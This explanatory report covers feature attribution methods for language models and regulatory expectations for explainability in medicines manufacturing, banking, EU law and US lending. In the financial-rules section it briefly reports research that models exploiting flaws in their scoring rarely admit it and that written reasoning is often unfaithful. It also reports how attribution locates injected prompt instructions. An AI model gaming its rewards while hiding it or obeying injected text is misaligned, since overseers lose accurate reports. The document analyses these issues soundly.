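Even fast methods have trouble with long texts. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method, which uses second derivatives, took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens each. Splitting the text into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54. These inputs were only a few pages long, and a contract or a set of company accounts can be many times longer. Other methods search in stages for the relevant passages. One of them, TracLLM, did best in most of Trinh and colleagues' tests of whether the selected passages were necessary and sufficient for a correct answer.

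Long answers cause a different problem, because the model's earlier words influence its later ones. Suppose a report gives revenue of 120 and costs of 80, and the model writes "profit was 40" and then "so the company can pay a dividend". The dividend claim may depend almost entirely on the profit statement. If a method counts only the prompt's direct influence, revenue and costs appear to contribute almost nothing to the dividend claim. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through the earlier output, using graphs that connect tokens rather than internal features. For example, the dividend claim might draw 10% of its influence directly from the revenue figure and 90% from "profit was 40", which draws equally on revenue and costs. Revenue would then get 55% of the attribution and costs 45%.

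ContextCite has the same limitation when it explains one statement in a longer answer, because it keeps the preceding text fixed. Explaining the whole answer avoids this but doesn't show which sentence of the prompt led to which statement. The problem grows when an LLM works as an agent over many turns and uses outside tools. According to *Tokengeist* (2026), existing methods for long contexts treat the context as one flat input and explain a single output, while an agent's context may contain text the model wrote earlier.

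### Models available only through an interface

AttnLRP needs the model's weights, and ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which many commercial interfaces don't return. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports strong results from using a single attention head to locate the source of an answer, but notes that the method can't be applied directly to closed models such as Claude or ChatGPT.

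*SMA* (2025) estimates token contributions for closed models by fitting a LIME-style regression to the changes in the output. If the interface returns only text, the tester must first convert those changes to numbers, for instance by measuring similarity to the original answer. The model may also word its answer differently each time, which adds noise.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't require running the LLM again for each explanation. Rezaee and colleagues collect prompts and answers from the LLM and use them to train a second model, which scores how well prompt sentences and answer sentences fit together. They then use this model to train a third, which selects the prompt sentences most relevant to a chosen part of an answer. The third model could select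 a sentence that is on the same topic as the answer but had no effect on it. They train with mismatched pieces of text to discourage this, but they describe the attribution as observational, not causal.

When a customer suspects that a passage in the prompt influenced a single important answer, they can test this by running the prompt repeatedly with and without the passage. If a claim appears in 18 of 20 answers with the passage and in 3 of 20 without it, the passage clearly influences the claim. This test takes only 40 requests.

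### Why written reasoning is not an attribution

An easier option is to ask the model for its reasons, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. But this text is also model output, and it doesn't measure how the answer would change if part of the input were different. A fluent explanation may omit the feature that decided the case. Rezaee and colleagues call it circular to use a process to explain itself.

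Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can still influence that answer, because the model's own text becomes part of its input. But the reasoning may not accurately describe how the model reached the answer. For example, a model might write at length about an applicant's income and reach a decision that depends on the applicant's postcode.

A tester can check whether the written reasoning omits a decisive feature by changing the suspected feature. Suppose changing only the postcode reverses 60 of 200 loan recommendations, and the written reasoning mentions the postcode in 3 of those 60 cases. The reasoning then omits a decisive feature in 95% of those cases. To find out whether the answer depends on the reasoning, the tester can insert an error into the reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the answer rarely changes, the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

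Some financial firms use LLMs to put SHAP values into words for staff. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) warns that such explanations may be plausible without being faithful to the underlying model. If the stored attribution is −60 for missed payments and −40 for income, but the text gives low income as the main reason, the LLM has misstated the attribution. Software can catch this error by comparing the order of the reasons in the text with the stored numbers.

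### Can any current method satisfy financial rules?

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argue that current methods cannot meet the explainability requirements for LLM-based financial systems. They examine six regulatory frameworks, including those of the EU, the US and the UK, and call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater". In their view, either LLMs must become much easier to interpret or firms must restrict how they use them. They give three technical reasons:

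- The cost of exact SHAP values doubles with every additional token.
- LIME can rank features differently when someone repeats it on the same input.
- Written reasoning is often unfaithful. In one set of experiments, only 1 of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had caused the bias. In another, models that had learned to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

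The first reason is true but weak, because exact calculation is just as impractical for an ordinary model with 50 columns, and analysts use approximations instead. The number of features also depends on how the analyst divides the input. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) applies SHAP to LLMs that classify financial records. If a record has 12 fields and the software removes whole fields, there are 4,096 subsets, however many tokens the fields contain. When the only possible answers are "approve" and "refuse", the probability of "approve" can serve as an ordinary score.

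LIME's instability is partly sampling error, which more runs can reduce, though they require more computation. The evidence on written reasoning is the most worrying of the three. It is a strong argument against giving a customer the model's own account of a refusal, but it doesn't apply to attributions that a firm has computed and tested separately, because those are a different kind of explanation.

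"Cannot" is therefore too strong as a technical claim about every LLM in finance, but it is more convincing for systems with several components. *Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (2026) points out that attribution commonly explains one model or one prediction at a time, while a financial output may depend on retrieved documents, several specialised models and the software that chooses between them. An accurate attribution for the last model would not show why the system retrieved one document and left out another.

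### Uses that hold up

The best-supported use of feature attribution for large language models is finding the passage that led to an answer. A person can read the highest-ranked sentences, check whether they support the claim, and remove them to see whether the answer changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues automated the reading step by giving Llama-3-8B only the top-ranked sentences and asking whether its own answer was correct. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with these sentences alone than with the whole context.

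Generating new answers from the top-ranked sentences alone also improved average accuracy on both datasets. This works for questions with a short answer somewhere in a long text. It is riskier when the answer depends on an exception elsewhere in a contract, because the first answer may not have reflected the exception, and the attribution would then rank the exception low.

Attribution can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take control of the model's answer. In tests of two kinds of attack, ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time. This makes it useful for investigating an answer that already looks suspicious. The tests don't show how well it would work as an automatic alarm, because every answer has a highest-ranked sentence, even when nobody has tampered with the document.

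## What do regulators expect of developers and operators?

Regulators mostly expect a developer to show that a model suits its purpose and an operator to understand its output, and they leave the method open. Few regulatory texts mention feature attribution. The one that calls for it most directly, an annex on medicines manufacturing, was still a draft in November 2026. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it names no attribution method. In finance, Guo, Wu and Yiu argue that LLMs can't meet the explainability requirements.

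### Medicines manufacturing: draft Annex 22

The draft Annex 22, the PIC/S and EU text on artificial intelligence in medicines manufacturing, went out for comment in July 2025 together with revised rules on documentation and computerised systems (European Commission, *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*). EudraLex Volume 4, the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, interprets binding law and doesn't create duties of its own, so the draft uses "should" throughout. Inspectors still assess factories against the guide, and a manufacturer that departs from it needs to show that its approach achieves the same result. According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), an opinion article in a pharmaceutical trade magazine, companies exporting medicines to the EU have to meet the same standards.

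The draft covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, so they don't keep learning in use, and deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs.

Two clauses concern attribution. Under clause 8.1, the system should record the features in the test data that contributed to a particular classification or decision, such as a rejection. Where applicable, the manufacturer should use SHAP, LIME or heat maps to highlight the main factors. Under clause 8.2, someone should review these features before the test results are approved, to make sure the model relies on relevant and appropriate ones.

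Suppose a camera model classifies all 2,000 test vials correctly, rejecting the 100 defective ones. The heat maps mark a crack or a particle in 88 of the rejected vials, but the printed label in the other 12. Under clause 8.2, a reviewer has to deal with those 12 cases before approving the test. The reviewer might find that the 12 vials came from one faulty batch with an unusual label. If so, the model could miss the same defect in a vial with a normal label.

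The words "where applicable" qualify the choice of technique, but not the duty to record contributing features. A manufacturer with a small decision tree could simply record the branches that led to each rejection. A global ranking alone probably wouldn't satisfy clause 8.1, because the clause refers to a particular decision. It is less clear whether the manufacturer has to explain every test case. The next section of the draft recommends logging a confidence score for "each prediction or classification outcome", but clause 8.1 has no such wording. Occlusion on a 7 by 7 grid would take about eight minutes for all 2,000 vials at 5 milliseconds a run, so computing time is a poor reason to explain only a few.

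The draft's glossary also defines a feature as "a pattern in data" that can be reduced to a simpler representation, which differs from the usual meaning in attribution. A crack is such a pattern, whereas SHAP and heat maps assign numbers to columns or pixels. On a strict reading, storing a heat map's pixel values would not be enough, because somebody has to look at the map and record that it shows a crack.

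### What the draft leaves to the manufacturer

PIC/S sets no threshold for the review, so the manufacturer must decide whether 12 labels in 100 rejections are acceptable. Under the draft, a process expert should set acceptance criteria for performance measures such as sensitivity and the F1 score before testing starts. No clause calls for a similar criterion for attributions or identifies who should review them. A manufacturer can still write both into the test plan, which should be approved in advance under the draft. That would make it harder to dismiss an unfavourable heat map later.

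The draft also doesn't mention a baseline, the number of samples or the treatment of correlated features. In the credit score example, changing only the baseline moved a feature's contribution from 7 points to 0. Two manufacturers could therefore follow clause 8.1 with the same model and test data and record different main factors. A smaller problem is that the scope excludes models that give different outputs for identical inputs, but two of the recommended methods, LIME and some versions of SHAP, can give different attributions for identical inputs unless the user fixes the random seed.

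The review can also conflict with the rules on independent test data. Under the draft, test data should not be used to develop the model, and staff who have had access to it should not take part in training or validation. A small organisation may let such a person take part if they work alongside a colleague who has not seen the data. Suppose the reviewer of the vials tells the developers that the model responds to labels, and they add training images with other labels and retrain the model. The test set has then influenced the model, so a good result on the same 2,000 vials is weaker evidence than before.

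The draft recommends recording when and how often each dataset has been used for testing, but it contains no explicit solution to the problem. A manufacturer could avoid much of the problem by first computing attributions on the validation data, where developers are free to act on what they find. The attributions on the test data would then be a final check. If that check still revealed a fault, the manufacturer would need new test data for the repaired model.

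Clause 8.1 applies only during testing. The draft does not call for attributions when a manufacturer selects or trains a model, or for each decision in live operation. During operation, the manufacturer should monitor the model's performance and watch for drift in the input data, but monitoring attribution drift would go beyond the draft. If the model, the system or the physical objects that the camera inspects change, the manufacturer should assess whether a new test is necessary, and clause 8.1 would apply to that test. For example, if the factory switches to a differently shaped vial, the old heat maps may no longer describe what the model responds to.

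A manufacturer that buys its model should have access to the test documentation and review it, even if the supplier trained and tested the model. The draft also calls for keeping all test documentation and the test data. The data would presumably include the recorded features, so the manufacturer could repeat an attribution later if the supplier still provides the same version of the model.

### When a person checks the output

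A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it should then monitor that person's training and performance as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, it may have to review every output. Giving operators a heat map with each decision may not be enough to ensure that they notice faults. In the experiment with hospital clinicians, heat maps didn't clearly reduce the harm from biased advice.

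Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a fault that reviewers missed for a different reason. A client's tool rated the risk of manufacturing problems from written reports. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked plausible on its own. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that one site never received a high rating, although some of its problems should have been rated high. The tool had learned from the data of a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. The model relied on words such as "sterile" and rated problems as low or medium when those words were missing.

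An attribution for one packaging report might not have revealed this. If the method works by removing words from the report, it can only score words that are present, and the fault came from missing words. Comparing average attributions between the two sites would have been more likely to reveal it, since "sterile" and related words would dominate at one site and be absent at the other. Dividing test data into subgroups, for instance by site, as the draft recommends, would have revealed the pattern without any attribution. For clause 8.2, this means a reviewer should examine attributions in groups as well as one at a time.

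### Generative AI and the final text

The 2025 draft excludes generative AI and LLMs from critical applications. In other applications, qualified staff should check that the output is suitable, and the manufacturer "may" consider the draft's principles where they apply. Attribution is therefore optional for an LLM that drafts training material, but an LLM should not release batches even with attribution.

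This exclusion could change. At a February meeting with EMA (2026), industry associations asked for more flexibility, including the use of LLMs in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. The regulators had by then received about 1,300 comments on the draft, and they took no position on the request. In June and July, EMA held its expert workshop to help shape a risk-based approach to generative AI in medicines manufacturing. Drapeau sees the workshop as a sign that the regulators are reconsidering the ban. This is plausible, but he says it is his own interpretation.

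In February, EMA expected to publish the final text of Annex 22 by the end of 2026. By June, it expected to publish in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on data and AI. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' working group planned to send a final text to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, so a manufacturer that designs its tests around clause 8.1 has to allow for changes in the wording.

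If regulators do admit LLMs, Drapeau expects four parts of the draft to be difficult to apply:

- A manufacturer can't prove that its test data are independent if it doesn't know what the LLM learned from.
- A model's account of its own reasoning may be a plausible story.
- The probability of a word is not the probability that a statement is true.
- A vendor may change the model without the manufacturer's knowledge.

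The objection about explanations holds for written reasoning, but clause 8.1 names SHAP and LIME, which don't rely on explanations the model writes. If an LLM only rates a problem as low, medium or high, a method such as ContextCite could attribute the rating to sentences in the report. A full written investigation of what went wrong would be much harder to attribute. For a simple rating task, the unknown training data and the vendor's updates seem to be bigger obstacles than attribution.

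### Medical devices

The next most direct expectation comes from a medical device standard, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, which applies the usual risk-management process for devices to machine learning. It defines explainability as presenting the important factors behind a decision in a way that people can understand. The *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, says the standard emphasises that algorithmic explainability should include feature weightings where possible. The standard is voluntary, and "where possible" allows developers to omit weightings that would tell a clinician little.

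"Feature weightings" could mean the weights, which describe the model, or the contributions, which describe one decision. In the lender's first score, for example, income had a weight of 4 for every applicant but a contribution of −40 for one of them. A device developer who supplies either should say which it is, because a clinician deciding about a single patient would usually need the contributions.

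### Bank models in the United States

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had used since 2011. The new guidance, known as SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also apply to a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models.

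Attribution could help with one part of the guidance, the assessment of conceptual soundness (whether a model's design and assumptions make sense). A validator can examine the theory behind some models, but for others the agencies suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. They don't require either approach, and they don't name SHAP, LIME or any other method. Under the guidance, a bank with a neural network for credit risk could compute attributions and check whether the main factors are plausible. It could also compare the network with a logistic regression and investigate the borrowers on whom they disagree, which might not involve attribution.

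How much work a bank should do depends on the model's materiality, which combines the size of what it affects with the importance of its purpose. A model that prices a $5 billion mortgage portfolio needs more rigorous validation than one that sorts internal mail. The bank can judge materiality itself, but the people who challenge the model should have enough expertise, independence and standing to get changes made. An attribution chart that the same developers prepared and approved would not be an effective challenge.

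The agencies state that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not complying. A bank can therefore omit attributions without breaking any rule in the guidance. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. If the bank's credit model relies on a shortcut that causes large losses, the bank will have to justify what it did instead of using attributions. Other laws may also require it to tell applicants why it refused them credit.

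At the same time, the agencies withdrew more detailed material. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and the model risk booklet in its handbook for examiners. This gives banks more freedom to choose their methods but leaves validators with fewer official texts to cite when they ask developers for further evidence.

The agencies also say that a bank should understand the design, conceptual soundness, development data and performance of a vendor's model, even if the vendor doesn't share its code, data or method. Attribution methods that need only outputs can help, although they can't reveal what data the vendor used. If the bank adapts the model to its own business, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. After fine-tuning, for example, the vendor's attributions no longer describe the model that the bank runs.

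SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI models because the agencies consider them new and rapidly changing. It therefore neither approves nor rules out the explanations of a bank that uses an LLM to assess loans. Banks should use their general risk management to decide on suitable controls for these models. In April 2026, the OCC announced that the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models.

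The guidance also doesn't prescribe a method for monitoring a model in use. The bank should check that the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change, and compare its outputs with real outcomes. Attribution drift could help find the cause of a problem, but it can't replace that comparison.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, which include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, and AI in certain regulated products. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the Act's list of product laws covers medical devices and diagnostic tests. Medicines manufacturing as such is not on that list or the list of high-risk uses, although a particular machine in a factory might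 be covered.

The duties on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025* (2026), an analysis by a software company, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. After those dates, a company that breaches its duties can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (The limits are lower for small companies.)

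Articles 12 to 14 are the most relevant to attribution. They distinguish the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it.

**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. The article does not list attributions, and an ordinary log entry, with a time, a model version and an output, would not be enough to compute one later. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If a borrower complains after eight months, a lender that kept its logs only for the minimum period may be unable to reconstruct the decision.

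**Article 13** requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. They must also describe the technical measures that help deployers interpret that output.

**Article 14** requires effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or override it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

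A provider could argue that it has met Article 13 without attribution, which is only one possible interpretation tool. Suppose a loan officer sees a score of 230. The instructions might state that 8% of past applicants with that score defaulted, that the pass mark is 260 and that scores are unreliable for people with less than a year of credit history. The officer could interpret the score from this information but couldn't discover that it depends mainly on the applicant's postcode, which the officer might need to know before deciding whether to override it. The case for attribution is therefore stronger under Articles 13 and 14 together than under Article 13 alone, particularly for models whose faults would be invisible in the score.

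If a provider relies on SHAP charts to make its output interpretable, the instructions have to let a loan officer read the charts correctly. The officer would need to know at least the baseline and that a contribution of −40 for income doesn't mean a higher income would secure the loan. Providers don't have to use SHAP, but once they use it to fulfil a binding duty, a misleading chart could become a compliance problem.

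The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk don't change this. They were open for comment until 23 July, and Osborne Clarke says they add no new obligations.

### Insurance, test catalogues and standards

The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It covers insurance systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, such as most models for motor insurance. The opinion is formally addressed to national supervisors and interprets existing insurance law without adding new rules. Under the opinion, insurers should be able to explain the outcomes of their systems meaningfully and adapt the explanation to the recipient. A validator might get a full table of attributions, while a customer would need a short account of the main factors. Insurers can use attributions for both, but an attribution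 is not automatically a meaningful explanation.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) offers financial companies more practical help. Its *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* (2025) lists test criteria with suitable methods and tools, for both technical tests and document reviews. BSI wrote it to help banks and insurers throughout the EU implement the AI Act. Using it is voluntary, and passing its tests would not by itself prove that a system complies with the Act.

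The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes methods for meeting the objectives that different groups, including industry, policy makers and end users, have for the explainability of machine-learning models. It has no legal force unless a law or contract refers to it. It can be useful in a purchase contract, because a clause such as "the supplier shall provide explainability" would mean almost nothing unless the parties agree on an objective and method.

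### Required, recommended and permitted

| Text | Status | Legal force | Position on attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Annex 22 | Consultation draft on 4 November 2026 | Guidance on binding manufacturing rules, once final | Recommended in testing, where applicable |
| BS/AAMI 34971 | Published in 2023 | Voluntary standard | Feature weightings recommended where possible |
| SR 26-2 | Issued on 17 April 2026 | Not enforceable | Permitted as one way to assess soundness |
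| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Binding, with fines | Permitted as a way to make output interpretable |
| EIOPA opinion | Published in August 2025 | Addressed to supervisors | Permitted as a way to explain outcomes |
| BSI finance catalogue | Published in June 2025 | Voluntary | Suggests methods for testing AI systems |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Published in 2025 | Voluntary | Describes approaches to explainability |

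No text in the table makes feature attribution legally compulsory or calls for exact Shapley values, whose heavy computation Guo, Wu and Yiu treat as an obstacle. Whether a text recommends attributions or only permits them matters most when a company decides not to use them. If clause 8.1 survives in the final Annex 22, a manufacturer with a neural network would probably have to justify that decision to an inspector. A US bank would need to show that it had assessed the model's soundness in some other way, but would not need to explain why it had rejected SHAP. A provider under the AI Act would need to show that people can interpret the output.

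### Is proof of reliability part of any requirement?

None of these regulators explicitly asks for evidence that an attribution is faithful to the model. Clause 8.2 of the draft annex comes close, but the reviewer checks whether the recorded features are appropriate, assuming that the model used them. Suppose the vial manufacturer chooses a heat map method that mostly traces edges. A crack is an edge, so the maps mark the cracks and the reviewer approves them, even though they would look much the same for a model with random weights. The manufacturer would have followed the wording of both clauses without learning what the model responds to.

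A bank might obtain such evidence by treating an important attribution tool as a model in its own right under SR 26-2. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A bank could reasonably apply this definition to SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to estimate contributions from a customer's data. It would then assess the tool's assumptions, such as the baseline, and test whether its results are stable. The agencies don't mention this reading, and it would be excessive for a minor model. But if a bank relies partly on SHAP values to decide whether to approve a major credit model, an error in those values carries the same kind of risk as an error in any other calculation.

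The AI Act also leaves room for argument about how far its accuracy requirement extends. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their instructions must state the relevant accuracy measures. If the provider builds attributions into the system, a deployer could argue that the requirement covers them too. However, developers usually measure accuracy by comparing predictions with outcomes, and there is no such outcome to compare an attribution with. A court or supervisory authority would have to settle the question.

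The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, makes the clearest reference to reliability. *Task 3*, part of its guidance on explaining AI decisions, includes a checklist for organisations. One item is that all their explanation tools "convey the model's results reliably and clearly". Another is that it's clear who in the organisation is responsible for validating the system's explainability. The items set no test or threshold, so an organisation could tick the reliability item after comparing two attribution methods, or after only looking at a few charts.

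Regulators have reason not to prescribe a test, since faithfulness measures often disagree and a fixed benchmark would encourage developers to choose whichever method scored best on it. In a 2025 paper, the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with supervisors, recognised that current explanation methods have weaknesses, including instability. It suggested that supervisors might accept less explainability in exchange for better performance if banks have adequate safeguards. That is sensible for a model whose errors quickly become visible, such as one that detects card fraud. It is harder to justify for long-term loans, where the bank may wait years to discover that the model's performance was based on a shortcut.

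A regulator could ask for basic evidence without choosing a benchmark, by requesting one intervention with a control for each main factor. For example, the vial manufacturer could retouch the cracks out of some rejected images and check whether the model then accepts them. A clause asking for this would fit easily into the draft annex.

BSI concluded in a January 2025 white paper that explanations supplied by an interested party can't be trusted on their own. A model's developer usually has such an interest, and so does a vendor trying to sell it. Neither the draft annex nor SR 26-2 calls for the independent reviewer to recompute the developer's attributions. A reviewer who only reads the developer's charts can judge whether the factors look reasonable, but not whether the developer tried five baselines and reported the most convenient one. To find out, the reviewer needs to be able to run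 the model, and the buyer of a vendor's product has to secure that access in the contract.

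## Can an attribution give a person the reasons for a decision?

A refused loan applicant has rights against the lender regardless of what supervisors expect of the model. In the United States, the lender must state its main reasons for the refusal. In the European Union, it may have to explain how an automated system used the applicant's data. A lender can use an attribution to list the reasons US law requires, as long as the attribution describes the right decision and the lender words the reasons specifically. An attribution can't show applicants what they would have to change to get the loan, which most of them probably want to know.

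### The principal reasons under US law

The U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles applicants to a statement of specific reasons for any "adverse action". The term covers a refusal, the cancellation of existing credit, and an offer well below the amount requested. The lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. It can give the reasons then or explain how to request them.

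The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the statement must indicate the principal reasons, and it isn't enough to write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds three points that matter for attribution:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the lender must name it, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.
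- The lender may not leave out any principal reason, although the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.
- The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

A lender therefore doesn't have to disclose the size of any contribution. It only needs to know which factors lowered the score most, so an error in those sizes does no harm unless it changes which factors the lender lists.

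Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* gives two purposes for these notices, making lending decisions more transparent and helping to protect applicants from discrimination. The notices now do less to serve the second purpose. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes in effect since 21 July 2026, including the end of the "effects test", under which a neutral practice could count as discrimination because of its results. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will stop using statistical analysis to identify such practices under ECOA. None of the three changes concerns the statement of reasons. If an applicant's postcode was a principal reason, the lender still has to name it, but the applicant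 may be able to do less with the information.

### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, the CFPB (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify any. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) warned lenders not to tick the nearest item on its sample form if that item wasn't the real reason. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. If it cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough.

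The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 withdrawn documents, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal isn't necessarily final. A summary of the CFPB's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), mentions no disagreement with any document's content.

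The withdrawal removed no legal duties, because the circulars were only statements of policy. The act and the regulation still require specific and accurate reasons, and Regulation B itself contains the warning against ticking the closest item. Lenders have lost the agency's view on borderline cases. A lender that describes a profession as "insufficient projected income" can now defend that wording without an official example against it, but it would still have to show that the phrase accurately describes what the model scored.

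States can add their own rules. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI from 1 January 2027, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. A list of 300 data fields doesn't give a customer the reasons for the refusal. If the bank also provides the reasons, the customer can see which fields to check first, and the bank can rerun the model once it has corrected any errors.

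### Explanations under EU law

Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the GDPR contains no duty to state principal reasons. The Court of Justice interpreted the quoted phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

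The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company has to give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

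An attribution covers only part of this. It can show which data counted, but by the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, it generally can't be used to work out what result different data would have produced. The lender can follow the Court's suggestion more directly by changing the data and running the model again.

The GDPR right is also limited to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The right might still not apply if a loan officer really weighs the evidence.

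Article 86 of the AI Act fills some of this gap because it also applies when a person makes the decision. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system, such as one for credit scoring, can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

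Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the Digital Omnibus postponed. But that chapter defines which systems are high-risk, and it applies to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027, so a refused applicant would probably have difficulty relying on Article 86 before then. In the meantime, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment.

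### From contributions to a letter

A lender turns an attribution into reasons by choosing a reference applicant or group, ranking the features that lowered the score relative to that reference, and translating the top few into plain statements.

For the first step, the CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable reference groups. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who only just passed, or with the average of all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls are the reasons. If a score simply adds up separate points for each factor, the shortfall is

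sᵢ(xᵢ) − average of sᵢ over the reference group

where sᵢ(xᵢ) is the number of points the applicant receives for factor i. This is exactly the SHAP value for an additive model, with the reference group as background data. For traditional scorecards, then, SHAP gives the same result as a method that lenders could already use.

The reasons can depend on which of the two reference groups is used. For example, the lender's score is 200 + 4 × income − 30 × missed payments, and the pass mark is 260. The applicant earns 30, has missed three payments and scores 230. Suppose people who only just pass earn 22.5 on average and have missed one payment.

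| Reference group | Average score | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 330 | −40 | −60 |
| Applicants who only just passed | 260 | +30 | −60 |

She has two reasons for refusal when compared with all applicants, but only one when compared with those who only just passed, because her income is higher than theirs. The commentary allows either method, but the second seems more useful to her because she needs to reach the pass mark, not the average.

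A model with interactions has no separate points for each factor, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the effect of the interactions among the factors. In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed doing this with Shapley values calculated against a single reference applicant. The commentary allows any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the two methods it describes. That test is hard to apply to a complex model, because the lender must choose a way to divide the interactions before it can use either method.

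Grouping correlated features makes attributions more stable, but a group's name may be too vague to serve as a reason under Regulation B. A lender that considers only bank references, for example, should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". The CFPB's sample notices don't solve this problem, although the CFPB lets lenders design their own forms.

Blank fields can create a less obvious conflict between two of the commentary's requirements. Suppose a model deducts 20 points when an applicant leaves the employment field empty, and this is the largest negative contribution. If the lender had enough data to decide, the commentary doesn't allow it to give missing information as the reason for refusal, but it also requires the lender to disclose the actual reasons. The safest solution is to ask for the missing information before scoring the application.

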